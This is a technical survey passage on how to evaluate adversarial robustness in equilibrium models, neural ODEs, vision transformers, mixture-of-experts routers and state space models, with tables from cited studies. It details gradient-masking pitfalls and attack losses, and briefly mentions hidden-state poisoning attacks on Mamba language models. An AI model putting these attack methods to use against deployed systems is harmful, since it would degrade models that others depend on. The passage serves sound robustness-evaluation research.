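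A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) applies one layer f to its state until the state stops changing. The result is a fixed point, $z^* = f(z^*; x)$. Implicit differentiation gives the gradient from the fixed point alone, whatever path the solver took to reach it:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\left(I - \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial L}{\partial z^*}$$

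The inverse matrix accounts for feedback, since each change in the state alters the next state. Computing it usually takes a second solver. Unrolling takes less computation. It applies f a few more times from the solver's last state and differentiates through only those applications.

In a one-dimensional example, let $f(z; x) = 0.9z + x$. The fixed point is $z^* = 10x$, so the exact slope in $x$ is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Unrolling two steps from a state $\bar z$, treated as a constant, gives $0.81\bar z + 1.9x$, which has a slope of only 1.9.

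PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so this error would not matter if x affected the loss only through z. But it can matter when the loss also depends on x directly, as in z − 7x.

| | Slope of z | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model, solver run to the fixed point | 10 | +3 |
| Model, solver stopped after eight updates from zero | 5.7 | −1.3 |
| Implicit gradient | 10 | +3 |
| Gradient from two unrolled steps | 1.9 | −5.1 |

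The unrolled gradient has the wrong sign if the solver reaches the fixed point, while the implicit gradient, which people call exact, has the wrong sign if the solver stops after eight updates.

### The early claims for neural ODEs

Chu, Wei and Zhao (2020), in *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural ODEs are naturally robust because their solvers take small steps. Suppose f can change by at most K times the change in its state. After n Euler steps of size h, an initial error $e_0$ has grown to at most

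$$|e_n| \le (1+hK)^n\,|e_0| \le e^{nhK}\,|e_0|$$

They blame the vulnerability of residual networks on a step size of 1, which they believe invalidates this bound. But the bound holds for any step size, and smaller steps allow more growth over the same total time. With K = 2 and a total time of 1, a single step can multiply the error by at most 3, while the limit as the steps shrink is about 7.4.

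Their MNIST result can't be a correct measure of robustness. PGD at ε = 0.5 left 75.23% accuracy, but pixel values run from 0 to 1, so at that ε the attacker can turn every test image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier can give that grey image only one label, and the most common digit makes up about 11% of the test set, so its true robust accuracy can't exceed about 11%. Their attack took 40 steps of 0.01, too few to move a pixel across the allowed range.

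Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, began with a better stability argument and then tested their own result. Their network, SONet, evolves two linked states, x and z:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \sigma(Wx - \gamma z), \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(-W^\top z - \gamma x)$$

Here σ is an activation function and γ is a small damping factor. Without σ and γ, the equations only rotate the combined state, so two nearby starting points stay the same distance apart. Huang and colleagues prove that the full equations are stable when σ is strictly increasing and γ is positive, meaning that a small enough change to the input causes only a small change to the output, however long the equations run.

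The theorem does not specify how small "small enough" is, so it doesn't certify robustness at 8/255. Huang and colleagues also set γ to 0 in most of their experiments, a case the theorem does not cover.

SONet and SOBlock were both trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. SOBlock is a ten-layer ResNet in which the stabilised equation replaces only the first layer. The comparison model was the same ResNet trained with TRADES, and the perturbation limit was about 8/255.

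| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | Carlini–Wagner | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| ResNet with TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

Under PGD alone, SOBlock appears to beat adversarial training by more than ten points while having much higher clean accuracy, but the other two attacks reverse the robustness ranking.

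### How SPSA works without a gradient

Like the smoothing attack on k-Winners-Take-All, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) estimates the gradient from the loss at random points near the image. SPSA generates each point by randomly moving every pixel up or down by the same amount.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the loss is $3x_1 + x_2$. In the direction (1, 1), the loss has a slope of 4, and multiplying the slope by the direction gives a gradient estimate of (4, 4). The direction (1, −1) gives a slope of 2 and an estimate of (2, −2). The average of the two estimates, (3, 1), is the true gradient. For an image with thousands of pixels, the estimate requires many more directions and is still noisy.

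Huang and colleagues' attack used only 32 samples at each of 20 steps. Against the TRADES model, it was far weaker than PGD, leaving 65.97% accuracy where PGD left about 45%. Against SOBlock, the same attack left only 11.68%, so PGD was clearly missing adversarial examples for that model.

### Separating the solver from the stability

Huang and colleagues looked for the cause by training a separate model with each solver, using a larger network than before. They repeated the test on an ordinary neural ODE, which lacks the stabilising structure. Clean accuracy was between 92% and 95% for SOBlock and between 87% and 88% for the ordinary neural ODE. The table gives accuracy under PGD.

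| Solver | SOBlock, 20 steps | SOBlock, 1,000 steps | Ordinary neural ODE, 20 steps | Ordinary neural ODE, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, fixed steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta, fixed steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 71.20% | 63.20% | 42.69% | 13.14% |
| DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 63.87% | 46.20% | 36.19% | 7.75% |

Two other adaptive solvers also gave SOBlock high accuracy under PGD. The apparent robustness was present with an adaptive solver and absent without one, whether or not the network had the stabilising structure.

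Huang and colleagues conclude that adaptive steps mask the gradient, especially when a loose tolerance allows the step sizes to vary more. They recorded the solver's steps during a PGD attack. With a tolerance of 0.1, DOPRI5 first stopped at time 0.262, and by the thousandth iteration that point had moved to 0.244. With a tolerance of 0.001, the attack eventually made the solver take an extra step.

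The evidence for this explanation is incomplete because the fixed-step solvers used a step size of 1, so they solved the equation less accurately as well as being non-adaptive. Testing a fixed-step solver with many small steps would separate the two effects. An evaluator could also record the steps that DOPRI5 takes on an image, hold them constant while computing the gradient, and then test the attacked image on the unmodified model.

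The loss matters too. The Carlini–Wagner attack also relies on gradients, and it reduced SOBlock's accuracy to 0% despite the adaptive solver. Both it and SPSA use the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, while Huang and colleagues' PGD used cross-entropy. Running PGD with that score gap would show how much of PGD's failure came from cross-entropy, which had also weakened PGD on the classifier by Atzmon and colleagues.

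### Equilibria that absorb a perturbation

Stability might still help if a network pulled disturbed states back together instead of just keeping them from separating. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) introduces SODEF, a network designed to do this. An equilibrium is a state where f(z) = 0, so nothing changes. Kang and colleagues call it stable if every eigenvalue of the derivative matrix of f there has a negative real part, which makes nearby states move back towards it. They compare the effect to a noise filter.

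The one-dimensional equation dz/dt = −(z − 1) has a stable equilibrium at 1. If a perturbation moves the starting state from 1 to 1.2, the difference of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.0013 by T = 5.

SODEF puts such an equation between a feature extractor and a final layer that keeps the classes as far apart as possible. Training penalises features that are far from equilibrium. It also pushes each diagonal entry of the derivative matrix to be negative and larger in magnitude than the other entries in its row combined, which is enough to make the real parts of all the eigenvalues negative. Kang and colleagues prove that a continuous spread of features can't consist entirely of stable equilibria, so they aim to place the features near a limited number of these equilibria.

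This argument covers only what happens after feature extraction. If a small change to the image moves its features close to another class's equilibrium, the equation will pull them towards that class just as reliably. The strong contraction that should provide robustness also shrinks the gradient, so it can hide adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks. In the one-dimensional example, only 0.7% of the gradient remains at T = 5.

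Kang and colleagues found signs of gradient masking in their own model, SODEF. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, it was 55.59% accurate under white-box PGD but only 34% accurate on adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-18. They acknowledge masking as a possible reason but point out that SODEF still did better than other neural ODEs. The ResNet-18 examples were not optimized against SODEF, so even 34% may overstate its robustness.

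They also attached SODEF to a network trained with TRADES and reported that it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.69% to 57.76% at 8/255. The results for the individual attacks are suspicious because Square Attack was stronger than APGD against SODEF, leaving 62.21% accuracy compared with 64.15% for the better of the two APGD attacks. On the TRADES model alone, APGD was more than five points stronger than Square Attack.

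Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested this version with 1,000 images. They ran APGD with three losses on the TRADES model, where the gradient was reliable, and tested the resulting adversarial images on SODEF. SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for the TRADES model alone. The gap is only 17 images, so it is weak evidence that SODEF made the model worse, but the reported improvement disappeared.

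Kang and colleagues had also tried transferring attacks from the TRADES model, but they used AutoAttack, which returns the original image when it fails, so most of the images they transferred were unmodified. When Croce and colleagues repeated that procedure, SODEF scored 60.9%. Anyone transferring an attack should keep the perturbation that raised the loss most, even if it did not fool the model that produced it.

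Nobody in that study retested SODEF's most striking result. On CIFAR-100, without adversarial training, Kang and colleagues reported 79.10% accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Accuracy depended sharply on the integration time:

| Integration time T | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.00% | 88.15% | 88.00% | 87.92% | 88.00% | 88.10% |
| AutoAttack | 2.00% | 4.87% | 4.33% | 30.66% | 78.80% | 79.10% |

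Kang and colleagues attribute the jump to the longer integration time, which lets perturbations die away, but a vanishing gradient could also cause it. A simple test would be to run the full equation forwards but compute the gradient with a shorter integration time, as a form of BPDA. Another would be to try adversarial examples from the T = 5 model on the T = 10 model.

The retest covered SODEF and eight other defences, all of which ran an iterative procedure when classifying an image. Croce and colleagues found that the robustness reported for all nine was too high. Four slightly weakened a base model that was already robust. One of the nine repeatedly adjusted each image to make the classifier's answers more consistent. Its developers had reported 51.02% accuracy, but an attack that averaged the gradients from the intermediate images reduced this to 3.7%.

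### Attacking the states inside an equilibrium model

Researchers expected DEQs to resist small perturbations because a fixed point should attract nearby states. Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, show that a DEQ without adversarial training has no such resistance. Ten steps of PGD with an unrolled gradient reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.53% to 0%.

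They then adversarially trained DEQs at 8/255. Some used the implicit gradient to generate attacks and update the weights, while others used five unrolled steps for both. Their DEQ-Large has about 10 million parameters, like the ResNet-18 they compare it with. DEQ-Large finds the fixed point with Broyden's method, which updates the state using an approximate inverse matrix, $B_n$, that it improves as it runs.

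With only eight solver updates, the DEQ trained on the implicit gradient did not reach a fixed point. Applying f once more still changed its state by over 75%. Its clean accuracy was 78.24%, and PGD with the implicit gradient raised this slightly, to 79.97%. An unrolled gradient lowered accuracy to 37.07%, and Square Attack lowered it to 5.95%. As in the one-dimensional example, the implicit gradient described a fixed point that the solver had not reached.

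This problem is easy to detect by measuring how much another application of f changes the state:

$$\frac{\|f(z_n;x)-z_n\|_2}{\|f(z_n;x)\|_2}$$

An evaluator should also measure this on attacked images, because an attack can stop a solver from converging. More solver updates fixed the problem in training, and so did using the unrolled gradient, which brought the measure down to 0.04.

A different problem remained even when the solver converged. Yang and colleagues read an answer from each intermediate state $z_n$ and found that some of these answers stayed correct under PGD much more often than the final one, a pattern they call robustness accumulation. The attack had computed its loss and gradient at the final state, so it did not directly target the earlier ones.

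A developer could use the solver's earlier states as a defence. Yang and colleagues tried two such defences, stopping the solver early and averaging all its states before classifying. They built two gradients to attack both.

**Unrolled intermediates.** The attacker starts at an intermediate state $z_n$, applies f a few times, and differentiates through those applications. The number λ controls how far each one moves the state:

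$$\hat z_{n+t} = (1-\lambda)\,\hat z_{n+t-1} + \lambda f(\hat z_{n+t-1};x), \qquad \hat z_n = z_n$$

**Simultaneous adjoint.** The attacker updates a gradient estimate $u_n$ alongside the forward solver and reuses its matrix $B_n$:

$$u_{n+1} = u_n - \beta B_n\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}u_n + \frac{\partial L(z_n,y)}{\partial z} - u_n\right)$$

Here β is a step size, and the derivatives are evaluated at the current state $z_n$. Multiplying $u_n$ by ∂f/∂x gives a gradient with respect to the image at every stage of the solver. With either method, the attacker can use the gradient from one stage or average the gradients from all stages.

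The table gives accuracy under ten-step PGD. The DEQ trained on the implicit gradient had 50 solver updates each for the forward and backward passes, so that it could converge.

| DEQ-Large, training gradient | State used to classify | Clean accuracy | Unrolled gradient at final state | Strongest PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled | Final | 78.03% | 42.67% | 42.67% |
| Unrolled | Early | 79.57% | 51.90% | 29.38% |
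| Unrolled | Average of all | 79.67% | 49.02% | 47.12% |
| Implicit | Final | 73.51% | 36.70% | 36.70% |
| Implicit | Early | 86.98% | 73.93% | 12.44% |
| Implicit | Average of all | 75.12% | 39.18% | 39.18% |

The early states were the least robust once the attacker targeted them. On the DEQ trained with the implicit gradient, accuracy fell from 73.93% to 12.44%.

Yang and colleagues' main results, 47.12% and 39.18%, both come from models that average their states. An ordinary DEQ classifies from the final state alone. When the better of the two models did the same, it scored 42.67% under PGD and 37.27% under AutoAttack.

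They describe DEQs as competitive with ordinary networks of similar size, and slightly more robust in some comparisons. On their larger pair of models, the DEQ scored 54.09% under AutoAttack, against 52.19% for the ordinary network. But PGD had already reduced the same DEQ to 51.70%, so its lead disappears when we compare each model's lowest score. The smaller DEQ also trails on that basis, with 47.12% against 48.51%. Both DEQs have lower clean accuracy, and both use averaging, a defence that the ordinary networks lack.

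These figures may overstate the robustness of the averaged models. The defence averages the states and then makes one prediction, whereas the attack computes a separate loss at each state and averages the gradients. Gu and colleagues had found that attacks on capsule votes were much less effective with separate losses than with one loss on the average vote. Against the DEQ, the attacker could differentiate through all eight solver updates and the averaging step together. That would take more memory but give the gradient of the computation the model performs.

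### Newer equilibrium and looped models

Some recent designs could make the attacker's gradient more reliable. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) proposes a DEQ whose gradient can be calculated exactly and which needs far fewer evaluations of f. They introduced it to improve training, but an evaluator could also use the exact gradient in an attack and would then have one fewer source of error to rule out.

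Looped transformers raise similar questions for language models. They repeatedly update a state with the same block of layers, and *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) lists DEQs among the early related architectures. Some recent versions are designed to move the state towards a fixed point. According to *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026), one uses a training penalty and another rescales the values passed from one loop to the next.

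Researchers build looped models for reasoning, and stability over many loops is not evidence that a model resists attacks. If the number of loops is fixed, the evaluator can usually differentiate through all of them. If the model computes when to stop, a small change to the input may alter the number of loops, as it alters the number of steps in an adaptive ODE solver. The evaluator should then target the state used to produce the answer, try several stopping points, and rerun the complete model to confirm that each attack works.

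## Attention, expert routing and recurrent state

Transformers, mixture-of-experts networks and state space models are used much more widely than capsule or spiking networks. In all three, the input affects how information moves through the network. Attention weights set how much each part of an image contributes to the others, a router selects the subnetwork that processes the input, and a recurrent state keeps or drops information from earlier in the input. A component-targeted attack uses a loss defined on one of these parts, as the vote attack did with capsule votes.

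### How attention can hide a gradient

A typical vision transformer cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector called a token. In every attention layer, learned matrices convert each token i into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The layer scores the query of token j against every key, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values:

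$$B_{ji} = \frac{q_j\cdot k_i}{\sqrt d}, \qquad A_{ji} = \frac{e^{B_{ji}}}{\sum_m e^{B_{jm}}}, \qquad o_j = \sum_i A_{ji}v_i$$

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and the middle formula is the softmax function. Each layer has several heads, which perform this calculation in parallel using different matrices. Many models also have a class token, which gathers the information used for the final answer.

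An attacker who controls one patch can change the value it contributes, and can also raise its key's scores so that other tokens take more of their content from it. Softmax saturation often makes this second route hard to find from the gradient. Suppose a query's scores for three tokens are 8, 2 and 1, and the attacker controls the third, whose weight is about 0.001. Raising its score from 1 to 2 lifts the weight only to 0.0025, but raising it to 12 lifts the weight to 0.98. The slope of the weight at the starting score is also about 0.001, so the gradient gives almost no indication that a larger change would make this token dominate.

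*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect in several vision transformers. On one ordinary photograph, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. The path through the values therefore determines most of the gradient signs that PGD follows, and an attack on the output proceeds almost as if the attention weights were constant.

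### Patch-Fool

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack based on the attention weights. The attacker may set the pixels of one patch to any values but can't change the rest of the image. This threat model differs from one that allows a small change to every pixel, and the patch is plainly visible.

The attacker first picks the patch p that receives the most attention in the fifth layer. The attack then raises the usual cross-entropy loss together with the attention that all tokens pay to p, summed over layers l and heads h:

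$$L(x+\delta,\,y) + \alpha\sum_{l,h,j}A^{(l,h)}_{jp}, \qquad \alpha = 0.002$$

The two goals can conflict. When the gradient of a layer's attention term points against the gradient of the output loss, Fu and colleagues remove the conflicting part from the attention gradient. Orthogonal PGD makes a similar correction in attacks on detectors. The table shows robust accuracy for DeiT-B, a large vision transformer, on 2,500 ImageNet images.

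| Loss | One patch | Two patches |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 22.12% | 1.32% |
| Output and attention, simply added | 63.46% | 16.11% |
| Output and attention, conflicts removed | 18.95% | 1.00% |

Adding the attention loss without correction made the attack far less effective, because the patch attracted attention without causing enough mistakes. The corrected version improved on the output loss by only three points. Choosing the patch by attention rather than at random helped by a similar amount, as the output loss left 24.76% accuracy with a random patch. Most of the damage came from allowing unlimited changes to one patch, which an attack on the output could already exploit.

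The size of the allowed change also determined which architecture looked more robust. Fu and colleagues compared DeiT-S with ResNet-50 while limiting how much each pixel in one patch could change. They chose the ResNet's patch by the size of its gradient.

| Largest change per pixel | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.83% | 51.16% |
| 32/255 | 45.83% | 35.18% |
| 128/255 | 14.50% | 24.64% |
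| No limit | 6.25% | 24.00% |

The transformer did better at small budgets and worse at large ones. These were the official pretrained models, so differences in training may also have contributed. Bai and colleagues' matched comparison had reduced this problem.

### Moving the loss in front of the softmax

Patch-Fool's attention loss uses the weights after softmax, so saturation weakens its gradient too. In the three-token example, the gradient of the third token's weight is about 0.001, but the gradient of its score is 1. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore put their loss on the scores. For head h in layer l, with n tokens and a patch at token i*, they average the scores that all queries give to the patch's key. They then combine the heads and layers with a smooth maximum:

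$$L^{hl} = \frac1n\sum_j B^{hl}_{ji^*}, \qquad L_{\text{attn}} = \log\sum_{l,h}e^{L^{hl}}$$

The smooth maximum rewards taking over a few heads completely rather than changing all of them slightly. Rescaling the queries and keys to an average length of 1 before computing the scores keeps heads with large queries and keys from dominating. A second version of the loss uses only the class token's query. Either version is added to the cross-entropy loss.

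One key can attract almost every query because trained models tend to keep queries and keys in separate clusters. Moving a single key towards the cluster of queries raises its score with all of them. Large learned matrices magnify the movement. In DeiT-B's first layer, the combined query and key matrices could stretch a vector by up to 175 times, compared with 0.8 times before training.

Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 16 × 16 patch in the top-left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images and ran 250 steps of PGD. Some runs added momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step. The last column shows results with the class-token version of the loss. Models marked 384 take larger images, so the patch covers only 0.17% of each image.

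| Model | Clean | Random search | Output loss | Output loss, momentum | Output and attention, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 70.8% | 55.1% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 49.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4% | 65.9% | 31.2% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 57.3% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0% | 71.2% | 58.8% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The attention loss found adversarial patches that the output loss missed, most clearly on ViT-B-384. But on both DeiT models, momentum accounted for most of the improvement. Without momentum, DeiT-B-384 looked more robust than ResNet-50, and adding it reversed the order even without the attention loss. An evaluator who compares a new component loss with a poorly tuned output attack will overestimate the benefit of the new loss. The ranking against ResNet-50 also depends on the patch being in the corner, since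 Lovisotto and colleagues note that a patch in the centre could hurt a convolutional network more.

Random search was weaker than PGD on every model, so comparing black-box and white-box attacks would not have revealed gradient masking, even though attacks using the output gradient missed many adversarial patches.

Lovisotto and colleagues also tested Patch-Fool's attention loss, using their own patch position and PGD with momentum. Accuracy under this attack was 17.5% for ViT-B and 52.9% for DeiT-B, well above the accuracy when they used momentum with the output loss alone. This supports their argument for attacking the scores before softmax.

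### Routers and experts

A mixture-of-experts network combines the outputs of its experts $f_i$ using weights $a_i$ from a router:

$$F(x)=\sum_i a_i(x)\,f_i(x)$$

In a sparse network, the router keeps only the k largest weights and sets the rest to zero. With top-1 routing, a single expert processes each input, and the ordinary gradient describes only that expert.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, tried to find out which part was weaker. They attacked networks with four experts and top-1 routing in three ways:

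- The whole-model attack used the network's real output.
- The expert attack held the router's weights at their clean values and used $\sum_i a_i(x)f_i(x+\delta)$.
- The router attack held the experts' outputs at their clean values and used $\sum_i a_i(x+\delta)f_i(x)$.

They then ran each attacked image through the complete network. On CIFAR-10, the experts were ResNet-18s and the perturbation budget was 8/255. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the experts were small vision transformers and the budget was 2/255.

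| Dataset, training and attack | Clean | Whole model | Experts | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard, PGD | 92.14% | 52.54% | 3.11% | 54.67% |
| CIFAR-10, standard, AutoAttack | 92.14% | 14.25% | 2.95% | 55.20% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, PGD | 79.08% | 53.74% | 73.85% | 78.91% |
| TinyImageNet, standard, PGD | 82.05% | 34.53% | 29.21% | 59.00% |
| TinyImageNet, adversarial, PGD | 70.77% | 50.94% | 42.09% | 83.81% |

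Zhang and colleagues conclude from the networks with standard training that the experts are much more vulnerable than the router, and they attribute this to the experts' greater complexity. The first row also supports a different conclusion, that the router evidently interfered with PGD. The whole-model attack could make the same changes as the expert attack, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 3.11%. PGD on the output missed adversarial examples for about half the test set, but it worked when the router was held fixed.

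They recognise that top-1 routing can make gradient attacks fail and try replacing it with a weighted average of all the experts. This lowers the whole-model figure only from 52.54% to 46.02%. But their attack uses the average on the forward pass as well as the backward pass, a weakness BPDA would avoid.

A more basic weakness of the router attack is that its loss has little to exploit when every expert classifies the clean image correctly, because no mixture of their clean outputs can then give the wrong answer. On the adversarially trained TinyImageNet model, the attack raised accuracy by 13 points. The high figures in the last column are therefore poor evidence that the router is robust.

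### A stronger attack on the router

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, designed a loss for the router itself. Let R(x) be the router's output for a video clip, e the expert it chose for the clean clip, and e′ the expert to which it gave the lowest confidence. With L again denoting cross-entropy and MSE the mean squared difference, the attacker raises

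$$L\big(R(x+\delta),e\big)+\lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{MSE}\big(R(x+\delta),R(x)\big)}{\mathrm{MSE}(x+\delta,x)}-\gamma\,L\big(R(x+\delta),e'\big)$$

This pushes the router away from its original choice and towards the expert it ranked lowest, which Wang and colleagues expect to be the weakest on that clip. The middle term rewards a large change in the router's output for a small change in the clip. The attack also gives each video frame its own step size, with smaller steps for frames whose gradients have been large.

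They tested a network with four experts and top-1 routing on UCF-101, a set of short clips of human actions. The network had received ordinary adversarial training and had a clean accuracy of about 50%. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255. The middle column leaves out the term for the least trusted expert.

| Target | PGD | Designed attack | Steered to the least trusted expert |
|---|---|---|---|
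| Router | 42.20% | 23.52% | 18.13% |
| Experts | 31.98% | 28.11% | – |
| Whole model | 22.09% | 15.05% | – |
| Whole model and router | – | 7.03% | 4.95% |

PGD on the router left 42.20% accuracy, and the designed attack lowered that by nearly 20 points. The joint attack, which adds the router loss to the output loss, lowered accuracy even further. Differences of a few points mean little here, because in another table from the same study, accuracy is 19.23% under whole-model PGD and 18.90% under the designed whole-model attack. The joint attack is much stronger than the others in both tables, leaving 6.15% accuracy in the second.

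### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies' measurements are compatible. In both, attacking the experts with PGD does more damage than attacking the router. Wang and colleagues found the opposite with stronger attacks, but Zhang and colleagues did not try comparable attacks on their router. The papers differ on the broader conclusion that experts are the vulnerable part, which Zhang and colleagues' earlier study can't establish because its router attack was weak.

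The two router losses also measure different things. Zhang and colleagues' loss measures whether new weights would spoil the experts' clean outputs. Wang and colleagues' later loss makes the router choose another expert, which then processes the attacked clip. That expert may be right about the clean input but wrong about the attacked one, and only the later loss targets this case.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the accuracy gap between the router and expert attacks from about 52 points to 5. However, Zhang and colleagues saw accuracy fall suddenly during ordinary adversarial training, which they attribute to the router switching to experts that had learned little robustness. The video attack exploits this same weakness. They then added a training term that made the second-choice expert more stable. With this term, the router attack became the more damaging of the two, with accuracy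 at 72.28% compared with 75.71% under the expert attack.

The effect of using video instead of images is unknown because the studies also differ in training and attacks. Attacking the 2025 image networks with the 2026 router loss, before and after adversarial training, would separate these effects. An equally careful attack on the experts is also needed, since Wang and colleagues put more effort into designing the attack on the router.

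Wang and colleagues also trained a network against their attacks on the router, the experts and the whole model. Its accuracy was 54.29% on clean inputs and 33.96% under the joint attack. Under the router attack, its accuracy stayed near 52% as the budget rose from 8/255 to 14/255. The router may have become stable, or it may have learned to resist only this particular loss. Since there are only four experts, an evaluator could target each of the other three in turn, requiring the attack both to route the input to that expert and to make the expert answer wrongly.

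### Recurrent state

A state space model reads its input one token at a time and stores what it has read in a hidden state h. Bonetto (2026), in *SpectralGuard*, gives the update as

$$h_t=\bar A_t h_{t-1}+\bar B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=Ch_t,\qquad \bar A_t=e^{\Delta_t A}$$

The matrix $\bar A_t$ controls how much of the old state is kept, $\bar B_t$ adds the new token, and C maps the state to the output. In Mamba, a prominent design of this kind, the step size $\Delta_t$ depends on the input. If A is −1 for one entry of the state, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of that entry's old value, but a step size of 3 keeps only 5%. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens individually, whereas a state space model can use only what remains of them in its state.

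*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) concerns inputs that overwrite a model's recurrent state. According to Bonetto, these attacks make the model lose information and reasoning ability, whereas most attacks on language models are meant to elicit forbidden output.

An image classifier can use the same recurrence by reading the image's patches as a sequence. Each patch affects its own output directly and later outputs through the state. If each step keeps 98% of the state, only about 2% of the first patch's contribution remains after 195 more steps. When a classifier averages all the outputs, the direct effect can therefore dominate the gradient, much as the values do in attention.

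An evaluator could add a loss that rewards changes to the state at chosen steps T:

$$L(x+\delta,\,y)+\lambda\sum_{t\in T}\frac{\|h_t(x+\delta)-h_t(x)\|_2^2}{\|h_t(x)\|_2^2}$$

Comparing an attack on the recurrent state with an equally long attack on the output alone would show whether targeting the state finds adversarial examples that the output attack misses. But a large change to the state may be harmless. If the output matrix C gives an entry of the state zero weight, the attacker can change that entry freely without affecting the current output. Some of the change may also fade before it can affect a later output.

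### Choosing an internal target

A component is worth attacking if it influences the network's decision and has a usable gradient. Evaluators should score the attack by its effect on the network's final output.

An evaluator can test how a component influences the output by running the network on a clean image while replacing that component's values with those from an attacked image. For a router, this means sending the clean image to the expert that the router selected for the attacked image. The evaluator should also send the attacked image to the original expert, because a change of expert may do harm only when the image is also perturbed.

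Counting how often the router uses each expert doesn't show how much damage an attack on the router could do. *Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan et al., 2025) found that some routers sent almost every image to the same few experts, despite a training loss meant to spread images across experts. An attacker could do a lot of damage by making such a router choose a neglected expert. Pavlitska and colleagues also switched off the router and used one expert for every image. In some adversarially trained networks, certain experts were more robust alone than the full network was with its router. Fixing the expert removes the router's abrupt choices from the attack, so masking by the router can't explain these experts' higher scores.

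If an influential component has a poor gradient, it is often better to compute the loss on the values just before the operation that causes the problem. These are the attention scores before softmax, the router scores before the top-1 choice, and the capsule votes before the routing loop.

An experiment by Lovisotto and colleagues on DETR, an object detector that feeds convolutional features into a transformer, shows why attacks on attention should be judged by their effect on the final output. They used a patch to make the detector miss objects elsewhere in 100 images and measured mean average precision, a standard detection score out of 100. On one version of DETR, a 64 × 64 patch reduced the score from 54.41 to 31.76 with the output loss and to 2.05 with the attention loss alone. On another version, with a 48 × 48 patch, the attention loss alone was less effective, reducing the score to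 32.60, compared with 27.69 for the output loss. Using both losses together reduced the score more than using the output loss alone in all 12 combinations of model and patch size.

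## Deciding whether an adaptive attack was adequate

An adaptive attack can fail for the same reasons as a standard one. Its designer may misunderstand the mechanism, choose a poor loss or stop too early, which can make a vulnerable model look robust. An adequate attack is one that would very probably have found an adversarial example within the threat model if one existed.

Suppose that 80 of 100 test images have an adversarial example within the budget, so the true robust accuracy is 20%. An attack that finds 95% of these examples defeats 76 images and gives a measured robust accuracy of 24%. An attack that finds 40% of them defeats 32 images and gives 68%. The evaluator sees only the measured percentage, so they need other evidence to judge how much the attack missed.

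### The definition and the scoring rule

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. They compare the final adaptive attack to the test set in ordinary machine learning, which developers should not use for tuning. If developers change the model after the evaluation, they need a new attack.

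They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computation, such as a cap below several thousand iterations. A model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. By this standard, the five- and ten-step attacks behind several claims about capsule and spiking networks were too short.

No single attack is best on every image, so evaluators should combine the results image by image. For a set of attacks $\mathcal A$ and N test images, where $a(x_i)$ is the image that attack a makes from $x_i$, the score is

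$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{a\in\mathcal A}\;\mathbb{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly after every attack. Suppose a model classifies ten clean images correctly, one attack defeats images 1 to 6, and another defeats images 4 to 9. Reporting either attack alone would give 40% accuracy, but only image 10 survives both, so robust accuracy is at most 10%.

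Comparing attacks image by image can also reveal gradient masking that average success rates don't show. Suppose PGD succeeds on 60 images and a gradient-free attack succeeds on 50, including 15 on which PGD failed. PGD has the higher success rate, as it should, but the gradient is probably misleading on those 15 images. Carlini and colleagues expect very few such images when the gradient-based attack is working properly.

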